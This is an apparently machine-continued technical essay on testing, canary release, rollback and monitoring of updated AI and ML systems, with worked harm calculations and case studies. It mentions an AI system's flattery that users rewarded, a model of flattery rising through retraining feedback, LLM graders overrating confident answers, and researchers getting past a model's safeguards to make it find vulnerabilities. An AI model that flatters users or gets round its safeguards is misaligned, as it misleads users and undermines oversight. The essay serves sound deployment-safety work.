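A canary release exposes some users to the candidate's outputs. Lonkar lists restrictions for this stage, including limits on the candidate's tools, number of calls, data access, running time and budget. For an agent that can alter records or start processes in other systems, Lonkar considers shadow running or human approval of each action more suitable than giving it a share of live traffic.

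The candidate must not change during the canary release, or the version in service will no longer be the one that passed the gate. Lonkar also wants the operator to name someone with the authority to stop the release. These precautions seem sensible, but Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent.

Rare failures take a long time to appear when the candidate receives only a small share of traffic. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to the candidate. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would then appear about once in ten days, with a 37% chance that ten days pass without any. Ruling out this failure rate with 95% confidence requires 3 million requests without a failure, which takes 30 days. After a full release, the same fault would cause about ten failures a day.

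A larger share would produce the evidence sooner. At full traffic, 3 million requests take about seven hours. The expected number of failures among them is three at either speed, so the small share does not make the evidence any cheaper in failures. Its benefit is that staff have time to react. The expected number of further failures after the first one is roughly

requests per day × candidate's share × failure rate × days until withdrawal.

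If staff take two days to recognise the problem and withdraw the candidate, it will cause another 0.2 failures on average if it handles 1% of traffic, and another 20 if it handles all of it. The two days correspond to the van's reaction time, and the share of traffic corresponds to its speed.

This calculation assumes that someone notices the first failure. Users in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update liked the flattery, so a larger or longer trial would have produced more approval.

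A small group of users may also leave out the people a fault would affect. If the spam filter misfiles messages from one small bank, and 50 of the provider's users are customers of that bank, a random 1% of users has about a 60% chance of including none of them. The operator can reduce this risk by choosing a varied group instead of a random one, or by switching to a different 1% of users every few days. Switching makes slow effects harder to see, because no user stays with the candidate for long.

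### A robot system that reverts

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for ROBO-COP, a robot system that combines a live trial, a fallback and automatic reversion. A language model plans each task and writes a program for it. The program can call scripted movements or a learned network that turns camera images and an instruction into motion. The system collects successful movements from its everyday work, including those from tasks that later failed, and sometimes uses them to train a new version of the network.

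The candidate then has a trial period of a fixed number of tasks. For the skills that the training was meant to improve, the robot tries the candidate first and falls back on the incumbent or a scripted movement if necessary. This creates a problem for the gate, because if the candidate drops a cup and the incumbent picks it up, the task still counts towards the success rate and makes the candidate look better than it is. ROBO-COP therefore also has a language model review what each of the candidate's own attempts achieved. Anyone who tests a candidate with a fallback needs a similar record of when the fallback took over.

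The gate also has two numerical conditions. The candidate's success rate on whole tasks may not fall more than a set margin below the incumbent's recent rate. The same applies to its success rate on each skill that an earlier update improved, provided the candidate has tried that skill often enough. Without the second condition, a candidate could lose those skills, because its training starts again from the original network. The system discards a candidate that the robot has used too rarely to judge.

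Zhang and colleagues ran ROBO-COP on ten simulated tasks, with 100 working trials of each, then tested the result on 50 new trials of each. They compared ROBO-COP with one system that never changed its network and another that trained a new network every 30 trials and put it straight into service.

| | Network never changes | New network every 30 trials, no gate | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success during the working trials | 68.7% | 70.3% | 73.2% |
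| Success on new trials afterwards | 64.8% | 65.8% | 73.8% |

ROBO-COP's gate rejected 5 of the 12 candidates. Several of the candidates were poor, but the trials did not lower success during the work itself.

The table does not isolate the gate's effect, because ROBO-COP also decides when training is worthwhile. Even on the four tasks where ROBO-COP kept the original network, it finished 5.5 points ahead of the unchanging system, so other differences between the runs must account for part of the gain. On three tasks that the original network could do without help, ROBO-COP finished behind the unchanging system, at 80% against 89.3%. The four tasks where the gate rejected the first candidate provide more direct evidence that it helps. On three of them, the system without a gate did worse than the unchanging system.

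Zhang and colleagues tried three tasks on a real robot arm, with a trial period of ten attempts. The gate accepted one candidate, and the robot succeeded on 14 of 20 attempts at that task, compared with 7 of 20 for the unchanging system. The gate rejected another candidate, and the robot succeeded on 22 of its 50 working attempts at that task, compared with 23 without the update, so trying the failed candidate did little harm. However, ten attempts are a weak test. If a robot really succeeds 40% of the time, chance alone typically moves its score over ten attempts by about 15 percentage points, so a gate that relies on them will often accept a worse system or reject a better one.

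### What rollback cannot undo

After a rollback, the old version may not run unchanged. The new version may have stored its memory in a format that the old one cannot read, or an outside service may have changed. Lonkar recommends keeping the old configuration together with the versions of its tools, the routing settings and the steps for converting stored data back, and testing the whole procedure before anyone needs it. Wu and Xu would also record exactly which weights and which serving software the operator approved together. Otherwise a rollback might combine old weights with new serving software that nobody has tested together.

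Rollback also doesn't undo the candidate's actions, though the operator can sometimes compensate for them. If an agent has paid an invoice twice, the company can ask for a refund, and if it has deleted a file, the company can restore a backup. Other actions are irreversible. Lonkar suggests identifying these before the candidate goes live and controlling them more strictly, such as by requiring a person's approval. This brings back some of the protection of a recoverable region, because the check comes before the action.

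The risk of leaking data is the clearest reason to check first. If a candidate sends a password to an outsider, the operator can change it, but nothing can make a leaked medical record private again. Giving the candidate a smaller share of traffic makes a leak less likely during the trial, and a fast rollback can only prevent further leaks.

Memory can also make the restored incumbent behave differently from before. In ROBO-COP, the language model writes notes about what works and what fails. While a poor candidate is on trial, it may note that the learned network cannot grasp a red block and that scripted movements are better. After the system reverts, this advice would steer the robot away from the incumbent network, even if that network can grasp the block. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the system revise the notes after every promotion or reversion. It corrects references to the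 rejected candidate and marks advice against the network as unverified for the version now in service. It keeps the advice because the incumbent may have the same weakness, which later trials can check.

A faulty candidate for an office agent could cause harm even after a rollback, through the memory it shares with the incumbent. Suppose the candidate misreads an email and stores the wrong bank account for a supplier. The operator rolls back the next day, and the incumbent, which would have read the email correctly, uses the stored entry and pays the wrong account. Restoring a snapshot of the memory from before the promotion would remove the false entry, but also everything true the agent had learned since, such as a customer's new address. If the system labels each entry with the version that wrote it, the operator can set aside the candidate's entries and check them one by one. The label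 has to carry over when the agent copies an entry into a summary or a spreadsheet, or the wrong account number will remain there.

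## What is lost while the candidate waits

While the candidate waits, users live with the incumbent's faults, including those the candidate would correct. In April the mail provider's new filter caught 260 more spam messages in every 10,000 than the old one, so on each extra day of testing the old filter let through that many more per 10,000. The loss grows if the incumbent is also getting worse.

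### How a frozen model gets worse

A model learns from data collected in a particular period, and that data can go out of date in two ways. In covariate drift, the inputs change, for instance because a hospital starts to see older patients. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, for instance because doctors start to admit patients they used to send home.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured how retraining frequency affects a model that forecasts how many beds a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, will need. The model estimates each child's probability of admission from what a nurse records when the child arrives at the emergency department, then adds up the day's probabilities to produce the forecast. The researchers trained the model on the first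 year of data, starting in July 2018, then replayed the next five years in order. They kept one version frozen and retrained nine others at intervals from a week to three years.

The frozen model's forecast was wrong by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.47 to 1.78 over the same period. Drift was modest until January 2022, shortly before Western Australia's largest wave of COVID-19 cases, so a study that stopped in 2021 would have made the frozen model look much safer.

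| Retraining | Average error over five years (beds per day) |
|---|---|
| Every week | 2.57 |
| Every month | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 2.88 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Every year | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was small enough that it could be due to chance. If this hospital retrained every week and held each new version for three weeks before using it, the data behind the version in service would never be much more than a month old, so the hold would probably add little to the error. A year-long review would probably add at least 1.5 beds to the daily error.

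An operator can miss such a decline by watching the wrong score. The AUROC, a popular score, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random patient who needed a bed than to a random patient who went home. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose 200 patients arrive each day and the model expects 19% of them, or 38, to need a bed. If doctors become more cautious and admit 24%, the hospital needs 48 beds, 10 more than the model expects, but the AUROC may not fall.

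Something like this happened at another Perth hospital, which also treats adults. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) froze a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023, on 455,496 visits. The average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than on the training data, but the forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds a day. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.02 beds.

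Frozen language models also become less accurate over time, at least on questions about current events. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated more than 31,000 questions from news published between 2020 and 2024 and tested models of that time on them. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, about what guessing would achieve. Part of the fall arose because the earlier events could appear in the models' training data, while later events had to be predicted. But most of the models also became somewhat less accurate over the period even when given the article that contained the answer. Giving an old model a search engine may therefore not bring it fully up to date.

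### Frozen models that held up

Some models stay accurate for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes a test on patients in Hong Kong's public hospitals. The researchers trained a separate model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and used all ten to predict deaths in 2018. The oldest model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the newest 0.878, a difference of only 0.026 between models trained on data nine years apart. The best model, at 0.881, was trained on 2013 data. Replacing it with the 2017 model would have taken a hospital some work and made its predictions slightly worse.

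*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports an extreme case, a model that predicted engagement with questions on an online forum. Its AUROC fell in a year from about 0.76 to below 0.45, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and others that found decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against treating that figure as a forecast for any particular kind of tool. An operator therefore has to measure the decline of its own incumbent system.

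Newer data do not guarantee a better model either. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compares fraud detectors over four successive periods. Retraining generally helped, but the best detector in the last period, by one common measure, was trained on data from the period before. Never updating was the best policy in the simulation where Feng and colleagues let candidates slowly get worse.

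Retraining can do damage when people act on a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond and prevent it, the records show alarming signs but no dangerous drop in blood pressure. The old model then appears to have overestimated the risk, and a successor trained on those records may learn not to give the warning. A gate that tests both models on the same records could even select the successor. *High Time for Pathology AI* sensibly advises hospitals to find out why a model has declined before they retrain it.

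### When an attack becomes public

An operator often has weeks to test a successor when the problem is ordinary drift, but less time when an opponent adapts. Some malicious software, for example, keeps generating new web addresses through which criminals can control it. According to *DRIFT* (2026), programs that detect such addresses get much worse within a year or two after they are trained, and yearly retraining helps only briefly.

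A published attack can make an approval out of date in a day. Anyone who learns the method can use it as often as they like, so the failure rate from the release test no longer applies. The system in service then stays open to the attack for as long as its successor is held back.

Anthropic had to repair a safeguard soon after releasing its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, outside organisations and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that it should have refused to look for. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

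The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that blocks dangerous requests, and restored access on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a gate that tested only whether the fix stopped the attack would have missed its main drawback. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

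The suspension kept people from exploiting the flaw while Anthropic prepared the fix, but it left users without the model for 19 days. Whether that was worth it depends on how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic argues that it was minor because weaker models that were already available found the same vulnerabilities. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders have heard mostly one side. The simple hold-and-verify rule doesn't include the option of withdrawing the incumbent when a flaw is serious. Withdrawal works best if users have a safe alternative.

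### Fast routes for urgent fixes

An operator whose normal approval process takes weeks needs a quicker one for emergencies and must decide which fixes qualify for it. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. The company says it will start preliminary measures against the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

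Other operators decide how much to re-test based on the type of change. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a trial in which the developer fully re-tested the software after changes to the model's architecture, but considered this unnecessary after corrections to the code. This saves a lot of work, but a small edit can have large effects. The bug that kept clearing Claude Code's memory was in ordinary code, and under a rule like this, the change that introduced it could have been released without the main test.

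The security company CrowdStrike put new versions of its program through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own staff and early adopters before other customers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Files that the program used to recognise new attacks took a quicker route, with an automatic checker and no staged release. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, a bug in the checker let a faulty file through, and Windows computers that received it crashed.

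CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but this did not restart the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows machines were back online on 29 July, ten days after the crash. The company had trusted the route partly because four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, somebody with no prior opinion who has seen four files, all harmless, should put the chance that the next one is harmless at only five in six.

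The crash was immediate and obvious, so an hour-long canary release to 1% of the machines would very probably have revealed it. Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised to release these files in stages, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists further acceptance checks among the completed work. A fast route can shorten the tests considerably and still keep the canary release, which takes little time when the likely failures are easy to see.

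Testing the repair process before an emergency also helps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that repairs newly found jailbreaks at least once a day and evaluates this process separately from the safeguards themselves. *Rapid Response* (2024) notes that quick repairs may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do substantial damage, because the repair begins only after the first attacker has succeeded.

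### Waiting compared with early promotion

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out a rule for administrators who have to decide when to install a security patch. They should install it at the first time t when

P(bad patch) × cost of recovery + cost of installing ≤ P(break-in) × cost of a break-in.

The probability that a security patch is faulty falls over time as other people install it and report problems, while the probability of an attack on an unpatched system rises as tools for the attack spread. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001. The median time before anyone announced a problem with these 20 was 17.5 days. Beattie and colleagues suggested installing patches after 10 or 30 days.

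Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the rule still makes sense. Unlike those administrators, a company that runs its own language model has nobody else to try the candidate first, so its estimate of the first probability improves only if it runs tests or a canary release during the hold.

A version of the rule for AI systems can use counts of harms, as in this example with invented numbers. A chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and the incumbent has a known flaw that harms users in 2 requests per million, or 20 a day. A candidate removes the flaw but has a 1% chance of having a new one that harms users in 500 requests per million, or 5,000 a day.

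A 14-day hold results in 14 × 20 = 280 harms. If the operator promotes the candidate at once and would notice and withdraw a bad version within a day, the expected number of harms is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. If that would take ten days, the expected number is 500. For the same candidate, whether early promotion is better than the hold therefore depends on how quickly the operator would notice and withdraw a bad version.

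In symbols, let h be the harm rate of the known flaw, T the length of the hold in days, q the chance of a new flaw, g its harm rate, and D the number of days until its harm stops. Early promotion does less expected harm if

q × g × D < h × T.

The number of requests per day cancels from both sides. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when D is 5.6 days. If D is one day, any hold longer than two and a half days loses more than it can save.

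This comparison overstates the benefit of the hold because it assumes that 14 days of testing would certainly find the new flaw. If the tests have only an even chance of finding it and D is ten days, waiting results in 280 + 250 = 530 expected harms, slightly more than promoting at once. A long hold is worthwhile only if the operator uses it to run tests that can find such flaws.

A canary release can do better than either choice. Suppose the candidate gets 1% of the traffic for a day, then all of it if nobody has noticed a problem.

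| Choice | Expected harms if a bad version is noticed in 1 day | If it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for 14 days, with tests that always find the flaw | 280 | 280 |
| Promote at once | 50 | 500 |
| One day at 1% of traffic, then promote | about 20 | about 470 |

Nearly all of the 20 harms in the last row come from the old flaw, which still affects the other 99% of traffic that day. The canary hardly helps in the ten-day case. The new flaw would harm about 50 people during the trial, but nobody would recognise the harm, as with the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A hold helps with that kind of fault only if somebody designs a test for it.

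The result depends heavily on q, which is usually a guess. When D is one day, early promotion stops being better once q exceeds 5.6%. Problems occurred in 18% of Beattie and colleagues' patches, though many were surely milder than the flaw in this example. The harm rate h may also rise during the hold. If word of an attack spreads and the rate doubles in the second week, 420 harms occur during the 14-day hold instead of 280.

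The rule also counts every harm equally, which is wrong when the operator can repair only one kind. Suppose the old flaw misfiles messages, which users can recover, and the new one would leak medical records. If the operator considers a leak ten times as bad, early promotion with one-day detection does as much harm as 500 misfiled messages, and the 14-day hold is again the better choice. For the same reason, D should run until the harm ends, which may be long after the rollback, as it was for some of CrowdStrike's customers.

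Operators tend to overestimate how quickly they would notice a bad version. They can test their estimate by putting a harmless fault into a canary release, without telling the staff who monitor it, and timing how long the staff take to withdraw the release.

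## Systems that update continuously

A system that learns while it works does not have to wait for the next release to improve, but it is harder to test. If it changes during a test, the result applies to a version that no longer exists. Composer, for example, gets new weights about every five hours. At that pace, about 100 newer versions would replace the tested one during a three-week test, and the result would not show how much their behaviour had changed.

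An operator can test frozen copies, restrict what an update may change, rely on a proof about the learning rule, or monitor the live system and step in when it gets worse. Each method gives a different guarantee, and many systems will need more than one.

### Testing frozen copies

The simplest method is to separate learning from service by continuing the learning on a copy of the system that no user sees. From time to time the operator saves that copy's weights as a snapshot, tests the snapshot, and puts it into service if it passes. The ordinary gate still works because the snapshot stays fixed during the test while the copy keeps learning.

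The drawback is that users get an older version. If a test takes three weeks and the next begins when it ends, a snapshot enters service three weeks old and is six weeks old when its successor replaces it. If the operator starts a test every week, so that three run at once, the version in service is never more than four weeks old, provided every snapshot passes. The three tests can share each week's labelled cases if the learner has not trained on them. But there are now three times as many candidates, so each needs a stricter test to keep the yearly risk of a false acceptance the same.

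A few weeks' delay would have mattered little at the Perth children's hospital, where monthly retraining was almost as good as weekly, but it matters more when an opponent adapts. The model still in training also receives user feedback only on the snapshot in service, not on its own latest answers. A fault that it develops in the first week may therefore go uncorrected until a snapshot with that fault reaches users, unless the test catches it.

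### Keeping updates within an approved range

An operator can also approve a set of versions in advance and let the system switch freely between them. A proof that covers a range of values for each weight allows this, as does Gordon's rule that an agent may always remove a step from its plan.

Tests can sometimes cover a range too. Suppose the mail provider's filter gives each message a score and files it as spam if the score exceeds a threshold. The provider wants to let the threshold move between 0.45 and 0.6 in response to users' clicks. Within that range, the filter misfiles the most legitimate messages at 0.45 and misses the most spam at 0.6, so the provider tests for each error at the threshold where it is most common. If the filter passes both tests, every threshold in between is acceptable, and the filter can change it every minute without another test.

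Drift can make the whole range unacceptable at once. The restriction also limits what the filter can learn, because no threshold will make it recognise a new kind of spam.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent, SEA, with a similar restriction. The weights of its language model stay fixed, and it learns only how often to use each of several written instructions, such as "localize and edit early" or "smallest diff". The operator can easily measure how much an update changes the agent, because it alters only a short list of numbers.

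Before SEA adopts a change, it repeats a set of earlier tasks and compares each score, between 0 and 1, with the best it has achieved on that task. It then calculates a cautious estimate of how much it has forgotten:

B = average loss on the old tasks + √((K + ln(2√t/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of old tasks, t is the round number, δ is the permitted error rate, and K grows as the learned numbers move away from their starting values. If B exceeds a limit, SEA shrinks the change and tries again, up to five times. The unused part of the limit determines how large the change may be.

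The second term can be large even if the agent has forgotten nothing. With 50 old tasks, a δ of 5% and K at zero, the term is 0.19 in the first round and 0.29 by round 10,000. An operator who allows a loss of at most 0.05 would therefore block every update. With 1,000 old tasks, the agent could start learning but would have to stop at round 14. Sengupta warns that the limit must stay above this rising term, or the agent stops learning. The estimate has also not been proven valid when the agent influences which tasks it meets.

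### Learning rules with a guaranteed average

A third method is to prove something about the rule that produces all the versions, rather than about any particular version. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) does this for models that predict the probability of a disease.

They start with a locked model and adjust its output. In the simplest case, the adjusted probability is

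p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s)),

where s is the original model's score and a and b are adjustable. If s is the log-odds of the original prediction, a = 0 and b = 1 leave it unchanged. If the disease becomes rarer, a might fall to −0.5, which turns a prediction of 20% into one of 13%. For each patient the system makes a prediction, learns the outcome, and updates its estimates of a and b by Bayes' theorem. The designer chooses how strongly the estimates hold to their starting values, so a few unusual patients need not move them far.

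The loss for each patient is −ln of the probability the system gave the actual outcome. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret from these losses. Type I regret is the updating system's average loss minus the locked model's. Type II regret is the updating system's average loss minus that of the best series of adjustments anyone could have picked with hindsight. A system that never updates has no Type I regret, but its Type II regret may be large.

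For this method, which they call BLR, the limit on Type I regret is roughly proportional to

(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d),

where T is the number of patients and d is the number of adjustable values. With two adjustable values, the limit is about seven times smaller after 5,000 patients than after 500. The proof assumes nothing about how the patients arrive, so it holds under any kind of drift. It does require that the system can always return to the original model, which means that the original's score has to remain one of the inputs.

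A variant called MarBLR assumes that the best adjustment may change from time to time. It can follow drift more closely, but part of its upper limit on Type I regret does not shrink as the number of patients grows.

Feng and colleagues tried both on 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, to predict a diagnosis of chronic lung disease. One version combined the locked model with a second model that was automatically refitted at regular intervals on all earlier data. The calibration index in the table measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, and 0 is ideal.

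| System | Average AUROC | Average calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Locked model, adjusted by BLR | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Locked model, adjusted by MarBLR | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Locked and refitted models, combined by BLR | 0.924 | 0.429 |
| Locked and refitted models, combined by MarBLR | 0.925 | 0.482 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |

Adjusting the locked model corrected its probabilities but hardly improved its ranking of patients. The refitted model ranked patients just as well alone as in combination, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy here. The combined systems also had better probabilities.

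The limit on regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable values, so it would be too high to be useful for a network that updates millions of weights. The combined system suggests a way around this. Its proof covers only the few numbers that determine how much the system relies on the refitted model, so the model itself can be as complicated as its designers like.

### How an average hides bad versions

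A guarantee about average loss does not rule out a terrible version. Suppose a system updates every five hours for seven months, producing about 1,000 versions, each used on the same number of patients. The locked model would have been wrong about 5% of all these patients. If 990 versions are wrong about 4.5% of their patients and ten are wrong about half, the average is 4.96%. The updating system then has a lower average error rate than the locked model, even though it was wrong about half its patients for a total of about two days.

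A system with a long good record can also get much worse before its average exceeds the limit. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues made the refitted model deteriorate suddenly by training it on only the latest 30 patients. Every updating method they tried got worse and then recovered. BLR still averaged a higher AUROC than the locked model over the whole run (0.658 against 0.624).

Averages over patients raise the same problem. In another simulation, a fifth of the patients belonged to group A and the rest to group B. When MarBLR took the groups into account, the calibration index improved from 0.590 to 0.498 for group A but worsened from 0.176 to 0.233 for group B. Both groups did better than under the locked model, but the proof did not guarantee this. Feng and colleagues note that per-group guarantees would require a separate copy of the method for each group, which would leave fewer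 patients for each copy to learn from.

A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for an operator who can accept a day of poor performance but not a year of it. If a single bad version could kill somebody, each version needs its own check before it goes into service.

### Learning which updates to approve

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) combines snapshots with a guarantee on the average. Each model the developer proposes joins a pool and does not change afterwards. The method, L2A, runs several approval strategies side by side, from one that approves everything to one that requires a statistical test, and learns which to rely on.

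All strategies start with equal weight. After each batch of labelled cases, L2A multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With λ at 1.6, the average setting in Feng's simulations, two strategies with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 per batch would have weights of 58% and 42% after one batch, and 96% and 4% after ten. Each prediction is a blend of the models that the strategies select, so several versions can be in service at once.

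One strategy never uses a model and always abstains, for example by referring the patient to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below this fixed loss plus a chosen margin, even if the developer proposes only bad models. Without the option to abstain, Feng says, none of the strategies would necessarily be safe under drift.

The proof assumes that no model's loss can rise by more than a known amount from one period to the next. A pandemic could easily break this assumption. The assumption of a fixed cost is also doubtful, because a hospital that suddenly refers every patient may not have enough doctors.

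In each of four simulations, L2A with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best of four fixed strategies, though the best fixed strategy differed between simulations. Repeated statistical tests worked well on stable data but badly when the patients changed each time a new model was approved.

Feng also replayed ten years of data on deaths in intensive care. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update brought the average down to 0.075, while L2A averaged about 0.08. L2A therefore did slightly worse than blind approval on this data, but nobody could have known in advance that blind approval would be harmless.

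### Alarms on live performance

An operator can also let the system run and watch for trouble. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes an alarm that goes off when a model's live error rate is clearly higher than it was before release.

The operator measures the error rate on a labelled sample from before release and adds a margin for chance to get an upper limit U. As labels for live cases arrive, a program keeps recalculating a lower limit L on the average error rate so far. The alarm goes off when L exceeds U plus a chosen tolerance. Like PACE's betting test, this calculation accounts for constant checking. If the live rate never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most a set figure, such as 5%.

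Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases before release, the margin for chance is 2.5 points and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm then goes off only if L exceeds 17.5%. With a simple formula for L, detecting a jump to a 25% error rate takes about 700 labelled cases, and detecting a rise to 20% takes about 5,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise reports that the expected delay is longer for less harmful changes. A rise to 16% will probably never set off the alarm, although it exceeds the 15% the operator meant to tolerate.

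The alarm is not triggered by harmless changes, unlike one that responds to any change in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently harmed the network's performance, although this distortion looked the mildest to the human eye.

A long good record delays this alarm too. If the model handles 50,000 cases with a 10% error rate and then jumps to 25%, its average error rate since release does not reach 17.5% until it has handled another 50,000. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and respond as soon as any test goes off. False alarms then become inevitable over time, and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test guarantees only that they come at least 20 cases apart on average. To raise that minimum average to 10,000 cases, each test's chance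 of a false alarm must be 0.01%, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed to detect the jump to 25%.

Another remedy is to look only at recent cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for patients in hospital with COVID-19. After every 500 new patients, a program checked the model against the latest 2,000 and updated it if its probabilities were off by more than about 3 percentage points on average. Every updating method the researchers tried gave much more accurate probabilities than the original model. Correcting only the overall level of risk, a single number, worked almost as well as a fuller adjustment.

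Labels often arrive late. If they take a week and the system updates every five hours, an alarm concerns a version about 34 updates old. Each version may have handled too few labelled cases to be judged separately. If detection takes 700 labelled cases and each version handles 100, the evidence covers seven versions and may not show which one introduced the fault. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to speed up detection without causing more false alarms. Prediction-powered methods generally use another model's predictions for unlabelled cases and correct them with a small labelled sample.

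The alarm doesn't show whether an update or a change in the outside world caused the problem. The operator can check by running a frozen snapshot in shadow mode on the same cases. If only the live system has got worse, the updates probably caused the problem and a rollback should help. If both have got worse, the cause is probably drift, and returning to the old version won't fix it. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove their guarantee for a fixed model and independent cases, so the proof does not automatically apply to a learning system, where each version depends on earlier cases.

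### Updates that change the data

An update can also change the data that the operator later uses to judge it, as when doctors act on a sepsis warning and prevent the outcome the model predicted. Sengupta describes a more extreme case, an agent that generates its own training data, helps to judge its own work, and builds its own tools. Most proofs about learning assume that the data, the evaluation, and the tools are independent of the learner. Sengupta points out that without this assumption the proofs no longer apply, though the agent may still behave well.

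In a simple model, repeated updates can either bring a system's behavior to a stable level or push it up without limit. Suppose a chatbot learns from ratings, and users who dislike flattery gradually leave. The first users prefer a flattery level of 1 on some scale. After an update to level x, the remaining users prefer 1 + s·x, and the next update moves the chatbot to that level. If s is 0.5, the level goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and settles at 2. If s is 1.1, it rises without limit.

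Sengupta relies on a general result of this kind by Perdomo and others, who showed that repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to each update. But the system can settle at an unacceptable point. In the example, flattery levels off at twice what the first users wanted, and the problem would not show up in the remaining users' ratings.

Including some data the model hasn't influenced helps limit drift. Sengupta cites a limit on how far a model can drift when it trains on its own output. With no real data, the limit after 100 rounds is 100 times the shift from a single round, but if a tenth of the data in every round is real, the limit never exceeds ten times that shift. For medical models, Feng and colleagues suggest withholding predictions from a random group of patients, so that their outcomes show what happens without the model. They acknowledge that this is difficult,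 and a hospital would need a good reason to withhold a warning that might save a patient's life.

An update may also affect how the evaluator scores answers. If a new instruction makes an agent sound more confident, a language model that grades its answers may give higher marks for the same work. Lonkar therefore compares the usual grader with a more trusted procedure, such as a human panel, on a separate sample for each candidate. If the grader measures a six-point gain but overrates the candidate by four points, the real gain is about two.

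SEA tests changes to its own prompt and limits before adopting them. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a conservative lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts ε × W, where W is the distance between the two versions' score distributions and ε measures how strongly the data respond to an update. If the lower bound is 0.04, W is 0.10 and ε is 0.5, the result is −0.01, and the change passes only if the operator tolerates a loss of that size.

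The gate also divides one error budget among an unlimited series of tests, so nobody has to know the number of candidates in advance. With a total of 5%, the first test gets about 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the hundredth 0.0007%. Later tests are therefore stricter, which makes the agent progressively harder to change.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 real programming problems. With one strong model, a control version with all the learning methods switched off solved 29, and the full system solved 34. But the full system ran without the gate, because a round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for everything else. In a separate run with only the gate switched on, the gate accepted no changes, so the agent was in effect the control version, yet it solved 36. Chance alone therefore produced a difference of seven problems, more than the five that the full system gained.

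The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the gate, and Sengupta acknowledges that the theory is incomplete too. Each statistical tool has a published proof, but nobody has proved that the combination limits false acceptances when the agent writes its own proposals and each accepted change alters the data. The operator has to choose ε because there is no reliable way to estimate it while the system runs. The condition under which repeated updates converge may not hold for large language models. Sengupta also designed a way to train successful behaviour into the weights, but has not run it.

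### Agents with fixed weights and growing memory

Many agents learn without changing their weights, by saving notes, collecting reusable skills or rewriting their instructions. In SEA, any change to the weights or to the software around the model creates a new version, and Lonkar likewise includes persistent memory in the version. Taken literally, these definitions mean an office agent that saves 200 notes a day produces 200 candidates a day, far more than any gate could test.

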